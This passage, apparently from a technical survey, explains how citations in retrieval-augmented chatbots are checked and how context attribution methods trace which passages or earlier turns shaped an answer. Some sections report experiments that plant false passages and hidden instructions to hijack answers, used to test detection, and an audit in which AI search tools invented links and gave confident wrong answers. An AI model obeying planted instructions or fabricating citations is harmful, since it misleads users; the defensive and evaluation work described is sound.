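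Checking a reply only against its passage can also let through a reply that ignored the conversation. *CHARP* (2024), a test set for dialogue systems, includes conversations designed to expose this. Its annotators rewrote the last user message so that nobody could answer it without the earlier turns. They generally supplied a short text with two pieces of information, one relevant and one distracting. A system can repeat the distracting piece word for word and still be faithful to the text. If passage 2 also said that children over seven pay half price, a chatbot that told the parent so would pass a support check without answering the parent's question. A full check therefore also has to cover whether the statement answers what the user asked.

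### Entailment models

Human checking is slow and expensive, so most large evaluations use a model to compare each statement with its source. Language researchers have long studied this task under the name natural language inference, or entailment. The model decides whether a hypothesis (the statement) follows from a premise (the source). Earlier systems used models trained specifically for this. Many now give a general language model instructions much like those for human annotators.

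*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021) showed that the earlier kind could do badly on conversation. Its benchmark, BEGIN, has about 12,000 replies that dialogue models wrote from a given piece of knowledge. Annotators sorted the replies into three classes: fully supported by the knowledge, not fully supported, and too generic to convey any information. The third class is useful because a lot of dialogue, such as "That sounds like fun!", contains nothing to check.

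The best entailment classifiers reached an F1 of only about 46% on this three-way choice. They relied too much on shared words, which a statement can have even when it contradicts its source. For example, "The Tram Museum is closed on Monday" shares nearly all its words with a passage saying that the museum is open. The score is out of date, because BEGIN's replies came from models of the GPT-2 generation and its checkers are equally old. Anyone adopting a newer checker can still test it on sentences like the museum example.

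### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarize the results once each statement has been checked. Citation recall is the share of statements that are supported by their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements. Under a common rule, a citation counts towards precision if its statement is fully supported and the citation either supports the statement alone or is needed to complete the support.

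Suppose the chatbot had added a superfluous [1] to the second statement of the tram reply:

- The Tram Museum is open on Monday [1]
- Entry is free for your child [1][2]
- The first electric tram line opened near Berlin in 1881

When the checker can see the parent's message, the first two statements are supported. The third has no citation, so recall is 2/3. Of the three citations, the first [1] and the [2] are good. The second [1] is unnecessary because passage 1 doesn't mention prices and the statement is fully supported without it, so precision is also 2/3.

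These figures depend heavily on the scoring rules. If the checker can't see the parent's message, the second statement and both of its citations fail, so recall and precision drop to 1/3. The annual evaluations at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), score whole sentences, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. To save money, assessors check only the first citation in each sentence. Under these rules, the first sentence of the tram reply gets 0.5 because passage 1 covers only half of it, and the uncited sentence about 1881 gets 0.

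| How the checker scores the same reply | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| By statement, with the parent's message | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| By statement, without the parent's message | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| By sentence, first citation only (TREC) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| By statement, with the message, leaving out the 1881 statement | 2/2 | 2/3 |

The last row follows *CiteEval*, which considers it unfair to penalize a missing citation when no retrieved passage could have supplied one. That seems right for judging how well a model cites, since the penalty would favor models that attach any vaguely related passage. But the parent has still received a sentence that no retrieved passage supports. A sensible report would give the score for citable statements and list the uncited ones separately.

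*CiteEval* also objects to scoring by entailment alone. In its main example, a reply about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the statement, so it gets a full recall score, even though a physics book would be more credible. Precision is too strict when the best available passage only partly supports a statement. The citation scores zero, although it helps a reader more than no citation would.

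For this reason, its annotators compared each citation with everything the system had retrieved, proposed corrections and then rated the result from 1 to 5. An older recall score built on an entailment model correlated with those ratings at 0.41 for single statements and 0.22 for whole replies. Using GPT-4o as the entailment judge and allowing for partial support raised these correlations to 0.61 and 0.53. *CiteEval*'s metric reached 0.73 and 0.67. Much of the gain seems to come from a stronger judge. The rest is harder to interpret because the metric follows the same guidelines as the annotators, which gives it an advantage.

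Poor answers can also get high support scores, because a chatbot can raise its score by saying less or by copying its sources. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports results for systems that answered long, many-sided questions. Human assessors gave the best-supported system 0.84 for both precision and recall. The same system came last of 20 in a separate evaluation of how much essential information the answers contained, with 6%. The system that covered the most essential information, 39%, scored only 0.36 for support.

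### How well automatic checkers agree with people

The TREC evaluations offer the largest comparison of human and model grading. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had NIST assessors and GPT-4o grade how well cited passages supported sentences from the answers of 45 systems. The assessors and GPT-4o gave the same grade to 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. On another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The higher figure is weaker evidence because seeing GPT-4o's grade may have swayed the assessors.

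GPT-4o judged support more leniently than the assessors did. In the first set, it labeled 1,211 pairs as having no support, compared with the assessors' 2,338. It tended to give partial support when a passage shared only the sentence's theme. It also sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, and in one case it confused police with security specialists.

The assessors were sometimes wrong. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to judge 537 of the disagreements afresh. For pairs from the first set, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. They had also occasionally found full support where there was none, perhaps because they already knew the fact. A second language model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more often than the independent person did, but this is weaker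 evidence that GPT-4o was right because the two models may make the same mistakes.

For the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues used GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available OpenAI model, as the judge. It ranked the systems in roughly the same order as the assessors but gave nearly all of them higher scores. It could still put two systems in the wrong order. The assessors gave one system a precision of 0.57 and another 0.41, while the model gave them 0.63 and 0.68. A builder can use such a judge to track broad differences between systems, but its score is not a reliable estimate of the percentage of citations that a careful person would accept.

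Three papers from 2026 report much closer agreement:

- *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) studied clinical claims that came with word-for-word quotations. Two annotators agreed with the model judge, deepseek-v4-flash, on 91.4% and 88.6% of 70 pairs, and with each other on 91.4%.
- *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in models that search the web, compared GPT-4o mini with the majority vote of three people on five classification tasks, using 200 samples for each. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.
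- *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested several judges, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They agreed with the stricter of its two comparisons, a set of 102 claims labelled by one annotator, between 80.4% and 90.2% of the time. Two people labelling 49 of the claims had agreed on 87.8%.

Newer judges probably explain some but not all of the improvement over TREC, since GPT-4o mini is a smaller relative of the judge that reached 56%. The tasks also differ. A short quotation is easier to check than a ten-sentence passage, and a yes-or-no verdict leaves less room for disagreement than three grades. In the last two comparisons, and among the clinical annotators, people agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with the models, so a better judge could hardly score much higher.

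The direction of the errors also changed. GPT-4o was more lenient than the TREC assessors, but in *Verifiable by Construction* the model judge was stricter than the annotator in every disagreement. GPT-5.2 was also strict and flagged, mostly as overstatements, 12 claims that the annotator had accepted. Switching judges may therefore raise or lower support scores even when the chatbot hasn't changed. Grading a few dozen statements by hand after each switch would reveal this.

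Agreement of 90% also means less in ordinary use than in these tests, which deliberately included many unsupported claims. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 statements, 50 of them unsupported, and a checker is right 90% of the time on both supported and unsupported statements. It would catch 45 of the 50 unsupported statements and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950, so about two in three of its flags would be false alarms. Flags are therefore better used to prompt a person to check the source than to delete sentences automatically.

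### Audits of deployed chatbots

Outsiders have run similar checks on commercial products. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in Columbia Journalism Review. The center tested eight search tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok-2 and a test version of Grok-3.

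The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and chose an excerpt from each. They gave every excerpt to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. The task should have been easy, because they used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

When the tools didn't know an answer, they generally gave a wrong or speculative one instead of declining. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some tools invented links, and some cited copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee an accurate citation. All eight tools date from early 2025 and are several generations behind the chatbots of late 2026, so the results are more useful for knowing which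 errors to look for than for estimating how often they happen now.

The test also differed from a support check because it involved finding the source of a given text, rather than checking whether a cited text agrees with a statement. The same link can therefore pass one and fail the other. An invented address fails both because there is no page to read. A copy of an article on another site passes a support check because the words are the same, but it fails the source test because it sends the reader to the wrong place and gives the original publisher no credit. An auditor should therefore open every link before comparing any text, and save a copy of the page because a later edit could change the result.

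Neither kind of audit can establish whether the model used the source. Recall and precision depend only on the statements, the citations and the passages, so a post-rationalized citation scores the same as a faithful one.

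## Measuring which passages the answer depended on

An experimenter can use a removal test to find out whether an answer depended on a passage, by taking the passage out of the context and measuring how much the answer changes. If removing passage 1 from the tram conversation stops the chatbot from saying that the museum opens on Monday, the statement depended on passage 1. If the chatbot still says it, the model could have produced the statement without the passage.

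### Leaving out one passage at a time

The simplest removal test, leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn while all the others stay in place. The experimenter can then let the model write a new answer and compare it with the original. Alternatively, the experimenter can keep the original answer and compute how likely the model would have been to write those same words without the passage. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage *i* in this second way:

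score(i) = log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages except i)

To score one statement instead of the whole reply, *ContextCite* uses the probability of that statement's words given the context, the question and the preceding part of the reply.

Suppose the model gives "The Tram Museum is open on Monday" a probability of 0.90 with both passages, 0.30 without passage 1 and 0.89 without passage 2. Passage 1 scores log(0.90/0.30) = 1.10 and passage 2 scores log(0.90/0.89) = 0.01, so passage 1 ranks first. For the sentence about 1881, both scores would probably be close to zero, because neither passage mentions the first electric tram line.

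Comparing probabilities can detect effects that comparing answers can miss. A drop from 0.90 to 0.60 would often leave the new answer unchanged, but it would still show in the score. However, the experimenter needs access to the probability the model assigns to a given text, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. Each probability takes one forward pass (one run of the text through the model), so a context of 50 passages takes 51 forward passes.

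### Comparing rewritten answers

Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, built a removal test that works without probabilities. Their system, RAGONITE, answers questions about an organization's internal web pages over several turns. It rewrites each follow-up question so that it makes sense alone, then fetches ten pieces of evidence, which may be passages, lists, tables or single table rows. When the user clicks "Explain", it goes through these steps:

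1. It groups pieces of evidence that say nearly the same thing. To do so it compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
2. It removes one group from the context and keeps the rest.
3. It has the model answer the question again *m* times, because the wording can vary from run to run.
4. It measures how similar each new answer is to the original, again by comparing embeddings.
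5. It subtracts the average similarity from 1 to get the group's contribution.
6. Once it has done this for every group, it converts the contributions into shares that add up to 100%.

In symbols, if s_ij is the similarity between the original answer and the *j*-th answer written without group *i*:

c_i = 1 − (s_i1 + … + s_im) / m

share_i = exp(c_i / t) / [exp(c_1 / t) + exp(c_2 / t) + …]

The temperature *t* controls how strongly the shares favor the top group. Saha Roy and colleagues added it because the plain shares could look uninformative, with 20% for the top group and about 16% for each of five others. They set it to 0.05, so when two contributions differ by 0.1, one share is about 7.4 times the other. The shares therefore work better as a ranking than as a measure of how much each group mattered. They also add up to 100% even when no removal changes the answer, so a system that shows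 them to users should check the raw contributions first.

To test RAGONITE, the researchers wrote 300 questions in 50 conversations about 215 public wiki pages, and translated them all from English into German. They counted an attribution as correct if the top-ranked evidence came from the page that contained the answer, and left out questions for which the search had not retrieved that page. On the remaining 364 questions, RAGONITE was right 79.9% of the time. A baseline that picked the evidence most similar to the answer was right 77.2% of the time, and RAGONITE without the grouping step was right 79.1% of the time.

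Removal beat the baseline by about ten questions, and its whole lead came from the German ones (81.4% against 73.3%). In English the baseline was ahead, 80.7% to 78.6%. The scoring also favors the baseline, because a page that contains the answer counts as correct whether or not the model used it. These results show that removal finds sensible sources, but they don't test its main advantage, which is finding the sources that affected the answer.

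RAGONITE takes about one second to answer a question and two more to explain the answer. Testing the groups in parallel keeps the delay short, but each question can still require paying for up to ten extra answers. These experiments used GPT-4o mini to save money.

### Removing passages at random

Leave-one-out becomes expensive when the sources are single sentences, since a long article may have hundreds. *ContextCite* reduces the cost by removing about half the sentences at once, chosen at random, and repeating this with a different selection each time. After each removal, it computes the probability of the original statement. It then fits a linear model to the results:

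log[ p(v) / (1 − p(v)) ] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v_i is 1 if sentence *i* was in the context and 0 if it wasn't, and p(v) is the statement's probability with that selection. The left side is the log-odds, which suit a linear model better than probabilities because they aren't confined between 0 and 1. Each weight w_i is sentence *i*'s contribution to the log-odds. A weight of 3 means including the sentence multiplies the odds of the statement by e³, about 20, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.95.

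The fitting method, LASSO, minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the amount of data the method needs. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to analyze a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the effect. The number of removals needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

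With 32 removals, the explanation still takes about 32 times as much computation as the reply, although the runs can happen in parallel and the same runs work for every statement in the reply.

Researchers usually judge such methods with further removal tests. The top-*k* drop is the fall in the statement's log-probability after removing the *k* highest-scoring sources together. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also tests the lower scores. For each of several random removals, the evaluator adds up the scores of the remaining sources and treats the total as a prediction of the statement's probability. LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities.

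By these measures, *ContextCite* with 32 removals matched or beat leave-one-out, text similarity and simple methods based on attention or gradients. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) later compared ContextCite with three other methods on three datasets and three models. ContextCite had the highest LDS every time, between 0.77 and 0.97.

Trinh and colleagues also point out that the measures favor methods built the same way. LDS measures how well a method predicts the effect of random removals, which is what the linear model learns to do, and the top-1 drop favors leave-one-out. They propose instead measuring how removing passages affects whether the model answers correctly. This changes the rankings, but it still relies on removal, so it isn't fully independent of the methods being evaluated.

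A more independent test is to plant the cause of an answer and check whether the method finds it. *ContextCite* reports a test in which instructions hidden in the context took over the model's answer. The method ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

### When two passages say the same thing

Suppose the search had returned two passages that both say children under seven enter free. The model gives the free-entry statement a probability of 0.95 with both passages, 0.93 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither. Removing both passages would therefore cut the probability by 0.85, but leave-one-out gives each passage a score of only 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, which makes it look as if neither mattered.

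The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles this differently. It imagines adding the passages to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds when its turn comes. With two passages there are only two orders:

- If the passage comes first, it adds 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83.
- If it comes second, it adds 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02.

The average is 0.425 for each passage, and the two values add up to 0.85. Leave-one-out correctly predicts that the answer will barely change if one of the two pages goes offline. The Shapley value divides credit for the answer between them, but 0.425 isn't the effect of any possible removal. The value also depends on what else the search returned. If it returned a third copy that added nothing once two were present, each passage's value would fall to about 0.28, although the first two hadn't changed.

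Now suppose neither passage is enough alone. One says that visitors in price band A enter free, and the other says that band A covers children under seven. The statement's probability stays at 0.10 unless both are in the context.

| | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability with one | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Probability with neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
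| Leave-one-out, each passage | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Shapley value, each passage | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Effect of each passage alone | 0.83 | 0 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, so they can't show whether one page confirms the other or completes it. Leave-one-out can distinguish the cases, especially when combined with a test of each passage alone (last row).

Real contexts often contain this kind of redundancy. Trinh and colleagues gave models cybersecurity questions with six passages each. They ranked the passages with several methods, including *TracLLM* (2025), a removal method for long contexts that prunes the search to save time. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the passage that *TracLLM* ranked first recovered, on its own, 86% of the accuracy gain from the full context. Removing that passage lost only 25% of the gain, because the other five largely made up for its absence.

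The exact Shapley value requires a run for every subset of the passages, which means 1,024 runs for ten passages and over a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls the computation feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also notes that one step in its calculation treats the documents as independent, which is unrealistic because documents that answer the same query tend to overlap.

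RAGONITE groups redundant passages and removes them together, which would reveal their full effect on the answer. But its similarity threshold is strict, so it might not group a sentence about free entry with a price table that contains the same information.

*ContextCite*'s random removals also help. In the free-entry example, an ordinary linear fit to the four possible contexts, without the LASSO penalty, gives each passage a weight of 2.57, which correctly shows that both matter. But it predicts probabilities of 0.25, 0.81 and 0.98 for none, one and two passages, when the true values are 0.10, 0.93 and 0.95, because a straight line can't represent an effect that mostly stops after the first passage. With more copies, the method may miss the effect altogether. If five passages repeat the same fact, a random removal has a 1 in 32 chance of taking out all five, so a typical set of 32 removals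 would include about one that shows their influence. Checking the model's predictions against a few removals held out of the fit would reveal a poor fit.

### Cheaper estimates

Liu and colleagues keep leave-one-out but make it faster. They store intermediate results for the text before the removed passage, which halves the work without changing the scores. They also test whole paragraphs first, and then only the sentences in the paragraphs that mattered. Finally, they replace the large model with a small one from the same family, and measure how removing text changes the probability the small model assigns to the large model's answer. Together, these shortcuts can be more than 300 times as fast as plain leave-one-out.

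The small model's scores correlated well with those of a 70-billion-parameter model. They could still be misleading when the large model has learned a fact in training that the small one hasn't. A passage containing that fact would then get a high score because the small model needs it, although the large model could have answered without it.

Other methods avoid most removals by using attention weights, which the model already computes when generating the answer. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights, and the obvious approach is to average the weights across all heads. In *ContextCite*'s tests, averaging worked almost as well as random removals for Llama-3-8B, but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

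Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that some heads concentrate on the relevant words while others attend to unrelated text. Their method, AT2, therefore learns how much to trust each head:

score(source) = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θ_H a_H

Here a_h is the attention from head *h* to the source while the model writes the statement, and θ_h is the learned weight for that head. The weights are the values that best predicted the results of 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples. Finding them takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single pass.

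AT2 did about as well on the top-5 drop and LDS as *ContextCite*'s approach did with many removals, even when AT2 was trained on general examples instead of the task at hand. It also worked when the sources were the reasoning a model writes before its final answer.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It uses the attention each region of an image receives to predict the effect of hiding that region. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, this takes 1,152 numbers per region. Since the attention weights already exist, the prediction adds almost no delay while the model is writing. But the predictor was trained only on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so it may be less reliable on wrong answers, where users most need an explanation.

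Redundancy affects attention too. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) showed in *AttnTrace* that when several texts push the model towards the same answer, its attention spreads across them and each looks less important. AttnTrace reduces this effect by drawing 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the texts, so that fewer of these texts share the model's attention at a time. It scores each text by the five of its tokens that receive the most attention, because the rest mostly add noise, and averages the scores across selections. This takes 30 passes, but over shorter contexts.

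Wang and colleagues tested it by using it to find planted text, as a security team might after an attack. In one experiment, they added five false passages per question to a searchable collection, from which the system retrieved 50 texts. In another, they inserted five copies of an instruction to give a wrong answer into each of a set of long documents, which averaged about 11,000 words. Each method picked out the five texts it ranked as most influential. The table shows the share of those texts that contained planted text and the average time per answer.

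| Method | False passages | Seconds | Hidden instructions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 33 | 17% | 192 |
| Each text alone | 87% | 2 | 94% | 4 |
| Shapley value | 82% | 152 | 68% | 456 |
| ContextCite | 83% | 180 | 72% | 411 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144 | 94% | 404 |
| Gradient | 11% | 2 | 6% | 9 |
| Average attention | 87% | 1 | 77% | 2 |
| AT2 | 66% | 2 | 87% | 3 |
| AttnTrace | 96% | 9 | 99% | 22 |

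Leave-one-out did badly because, as the free-entry example suggests, removing one of five texts that support the same answer changes little. Testing each text alone was fast and accurate here, but it should fail when the model needs two texts together. AttnTrace still found 98% to 99% of the planted texts in that case.

AT2 did worse than simple averaging on the planted false passages, although it had done better at predicting the effects of removing passages. A builder should therefore choose a validation test that matches the intended use. The planted passages are also easy to trace in one respect, because the model was very unlikely to give the attacker's answer from memory.

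The company that runs a commercial model can use attention-based methods directly, but outsiders can't see the attention weights. Wang and colleagues instead had Llama-3.1-8B read GPT-5's answers, and it found 92% of the hidden instructions when each document contained three. Substituting one model for another works better here because such instructions affect most models in much the same way. It may work less well for ordinary facts, because the two models know different things.

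Another method uses gradients, which show how fast the answer's probability would change if a source became slightly weaker. Computing them takes one backward pass, in which the software works back from the output to the input, but a basic version can perform poorly, as the table shows. One problem is that weakening a source slightly can have a very different effect from removing it completely.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, address this by estimating how the effect curves as well as its initial slope. They let each source fade gradually, from fully present at *w* = 0 to completely hidden at *w* = 1. If f(w) is the log-probability of the answer at each stage, the effect of a full removal is

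f(1) − f(0) = f′(0) + f″(0)/2 + f‴(0)/6 + …

A plain gradient gives only the first term. Liaw and colleagues compute that term exactly for every source and estimate the later ones by fading many sources at once in random combinations. They proved that if the later terms shrink fast enough, the number of model evaluations needed to keep the error within ε is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, however many sources there are. They also proved that no method using the same kind of evaluation can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

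Their experiment was a small proof of concept, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 12 short news items, one of which contained the answer. The later terms did shrink, at least over the four they measured. They say that testing each item directly may be faster with so few items. The method would be more useful for a context with thousands of sources. However, it estimates leave-one-out scores, so even a perfect estimate would give the two free-entry passages 0.02 each.

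### What low and high scores mean

A low score may mean that the passage was irrelevant, or that the fact was also stored in the model's weights, where it can't be removed the way a passage can. For example, if the model gives the museum's Monday opening a probability of 0.93 from memory and 0.95 with passage 1, the passage scores only 0.02, even if the model took the answer from it.

Trinh and colleagues tested this by scoring the passages for 1,987 cybersecurity questions, training the models further on documents that supplied half of those passages, and scoring the passages again. Scores fell for the three methods that rely on the answer's probability, and the passage rankings changed for all four methods. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56. The scores also couldn't be used to identify which passages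 the model had already learned, which requires other methods.

Trinh and colleagues regard the low score as a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model also learned the fact in training. *ContextCite* describes the score as unintuitive but expected, since the method measures what the answer relied on. Someone who only wants evidence for the statement could use a support check, which would find the passage whether or not the answer relied on it.

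The low score can mislead someone who wants to know whether correcting the passage would change the answer, because a model may give the same answer without the passage but a different one when the passage is altered. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, one model usually followed an altered passage even when it could recall the original fact. If the researchers had removed the passage instead, the model might well have given the same answer as before.

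The instructions in the context also affect the scores. RAGONITE's prompt includes an instruction to say when the evidence doesn't contain the answer, and GPT-4o did so for 199 of 600 questions. With such a prompt, removing passage 1 may lead to a refusal even if the model could give the museum's hours without it, and the passage will then get a high score. The same passage could score close to zero under a prompt that lets the model answer from memory.

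A statement can also get a low score because an earlier sentence in the reply already contains the information. *ContextCite* gives the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on the source that gives the birth year, but the model can work it out from the first sentence without that source. The experimenter then has to trace the second sentence to the first, and the first to the source.

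High scores can also mislead, because removing one passage can change the meaning of the text that remains. In an example from *ContextCite*, a text places John in Boston and Charlie in New York, then adds that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The answer may then change because the sentence about San Francisco has a new meaning, but the change will raise the deleted sentence's score. RAGONITE reduces this risk by storing each piece of evidence with its page title, the heading above it and the text on either side, so that most pieces make sense alone.

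Removing half the sentences at random produces text even less like what the model normally receives. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the resulting change in probability comes simply from the shorter context. An experimenter can instead hide a source from the attention heads, as AT2 does in training. This keeps the other words in their original positions, but a pronoun that refers to something in the hidden source still loses its referent.

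Finally, a regenerated answer can differ from the original by chance. Suppose the chatbot says "open on Monday" in nine of ten runs with passage 1 and in seven of ten without it. The difference is 0.20, but its standard error is about 0.17 with so few runs, so chance could easily explain it. Scoring the original words avoids this problem because the model writes nothing new. When that isn't possible, the experimenter can regenerate the answer several times with nothing removed to see how much it varies. If RAGONITE's answers were 92% similar to the original on average with all the evidence in place, then a group of evidence whose removal left them 90% similar would have contributed very little, even if its share was the largest.

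## Following a statement back through the conversation to the user's words

A removal test usually starts from a context that already contains the search results. By then the user's earlier messages may already have had most of their effect, because they helped determine what the system searched for. A trace that stops at the search results misses this part of the connection between a new fact and the user's words.

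### How earlier messages choose the passages

"What's open on Monday?" makes a poor search query, since it leaves out the child and the trams. Many conversational systems, including RAGONITE, therefore rewrite the question before searching. *Query Resolution for Conversational Search with Limited Supervision* (2020) defines the task as producing a query that keeps the information in the current question and adds the missing context from earlier turns. *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search* (2026) sets out the process in two steps:

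rewritten query = rewriter(earlier turns, current question)

passages = retriever(rewritten query, collection, K)

K is the number of passages the retriever returns. In the tram conversation, the rewritten query might be "tram attractions for a six-year-old open on Monday". Passage 1 would then be in the context partly because the parent mentioned trams.

A removal test on the final context can't detect this. Suppose the model gives "The Tram Museum is open on Monday" a probability of 0.90. If the experimenter deletes the remark about trams but keeps the passages, the probability might fall only to 0.88, because passage 1 still lists the museum. If the experimenter deletes the remark before the search, the system might fetch pages about swimming pools, and the probability might fall to 0.02. The drop to 0.88 measures the remark's direct effect on the wording, but measuring its total effect,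 the drop to 0.02, requires rerunning the rewriter, the search and the reply.

Even the direct effect of earlier turns can be large. Tannenbaum (2026, *Beyond the Final Prompt*) had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last message of 180 English conversations with and without the earlier turns. Another model judged whether the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do. After weighting, the answers differed that much in 44.7% of cases. When a summary of at most 160 words replaced the earlier turns, the figure was 30.8%. GPT-5.4 mini wrote each answer only once, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Tannenbaum also told it not to use tools, so the figures exclude any influence through search queries.

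*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The researchers traced about 30% of the terms in the first round of search queries to the latest prompt and 80% to the conversation history, so some terms must have counted towards both. Later rounds drew more on earlier search results. They caution that they can't perfectly tell whether a new term came from a retrieved page, the model's weights or reasoning that the logs don't show. They also found that, on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in replies matched search results that the reply never cited, so a trace that started from the citations would miss those pages.

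The relevant turn sometimes comes before the latest one. *Open-Retrieval Conversational Question Answering* (2020) found that nearby turns usually help retrieval more than distant ones, except when the user returns to an old topic. *History-Aware Conversational Dense Retrieval* (2024) therefore has the system judge each earlier turn's relevance before reformulating the query.

A builder can record much of this as it happens. The rewriting prompt in *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark for multi-turn retrieval, tells a model to label the user's last message as standalone or not, then reword it as little as possible without adding terms that aren't in the conversation. If the model's output follows these instructions, any new word in the query came from an earlier turn, and software can look up which one. *CMT-RAG* (2026) splits a question into sub-questions and stores the earlier answers that each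 one depends on, with the evidence for those answers. Existing benchmarks for multi-turn retrieval don't expose these links, according to *CMT-RAG*, so they can't be used to check such a record.

### Where a single pass stops

A reply can also draw on the user's words indirectly, through the chatbot's own earlier messages. Suppose the chatbot had answered the parent's first message with "I'll look for places that suit an under-seven who likes trams." When it later writes that entry is free for the child, it can match "under-seven" in that remark with the rule in passage 2, without using the parent's "six-year-old". An attribution method run only once, on the final reply, will probably give high scores to the remark and the passage and a low score to the parent's message.

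When a reply draws on an earlier assistant turn that itself drew on the user's words, the trace can stop at the assistant turn. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this provenance collapse in *Tokengeist*. It is a particular problem when the assistant turn contains a mistake. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that errors and invented facts in a model's earlier replies can carry over into later ones, so a trace that stops early may find a repetition of the error and miss its origin. They also found that 36.4% of user turns in multi-turn conversations are self-contained, so not every reply needs a long trace.

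Within a single reply, credit can get stuck on an earlier sentence, as in the birth-year example. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score a reply's intermediate steps as well as its answer, and pass their credit back to the prompt. They scale the scores so that the direct credit for each piece of generated text adds up to 1. The total credit that source *j* gets for text *t* is then

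total(t, j) = direct(t, j) + Σ direct(t, i) × total(i, j)

where the sum covers every generated piece *i* that came before *t*.

The same arithmetic could work across turns. Suppose 0.55 of the free-entry statement's direct credit goes to the under-seven remark, 0.40 to passage 2 and 0.05 to the parent's first message. If 0.9 of the remark's own credit goes to that message, the message's total is 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.545. A single pass would count only the direct 0.05 and rank the message last.

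Walker and Ewetz tested the method on arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, so they knew which sentences mattered. Passing credit back covered the relevant sentences better in 17 of 20 comparisons. They describe their graph as an abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation. The graph also leaves out negative influences. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that reason about images: the written reasoning gets strong scores, but the parts of the image behind it get weak ones.

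### Tracing backwards turn by turn

Tang and colleagues' method, Tokengeist, repeats the scoring at every assistant turn it reaches. It can use any base scorer, including average attention, AT2, AttnTrace and ContextCite. The steps are:

1. Split everything before the chosen words into sentences, and score how much each sentence influenced those words.
2. Give each earlier turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and keep the top three turns.
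3. If a kept turn is a user message or a system instruction, stop there.
4. If it is a tool result, jump to the assistant turn that made the call. Outside software wrote the result, so the model has no attention weights that would explain it.
5. If it is an assistant turn, go back to step 1 and explain that whole turn from the text before it.
6. Stop any path after eight links. If two paths reach the same turn, join them.
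7. At each turn, remove links that score less than 85% as much as the strongest one.

The cutoff in step 7 is relative because attention scores are small and vary from one part of a conversation to another.

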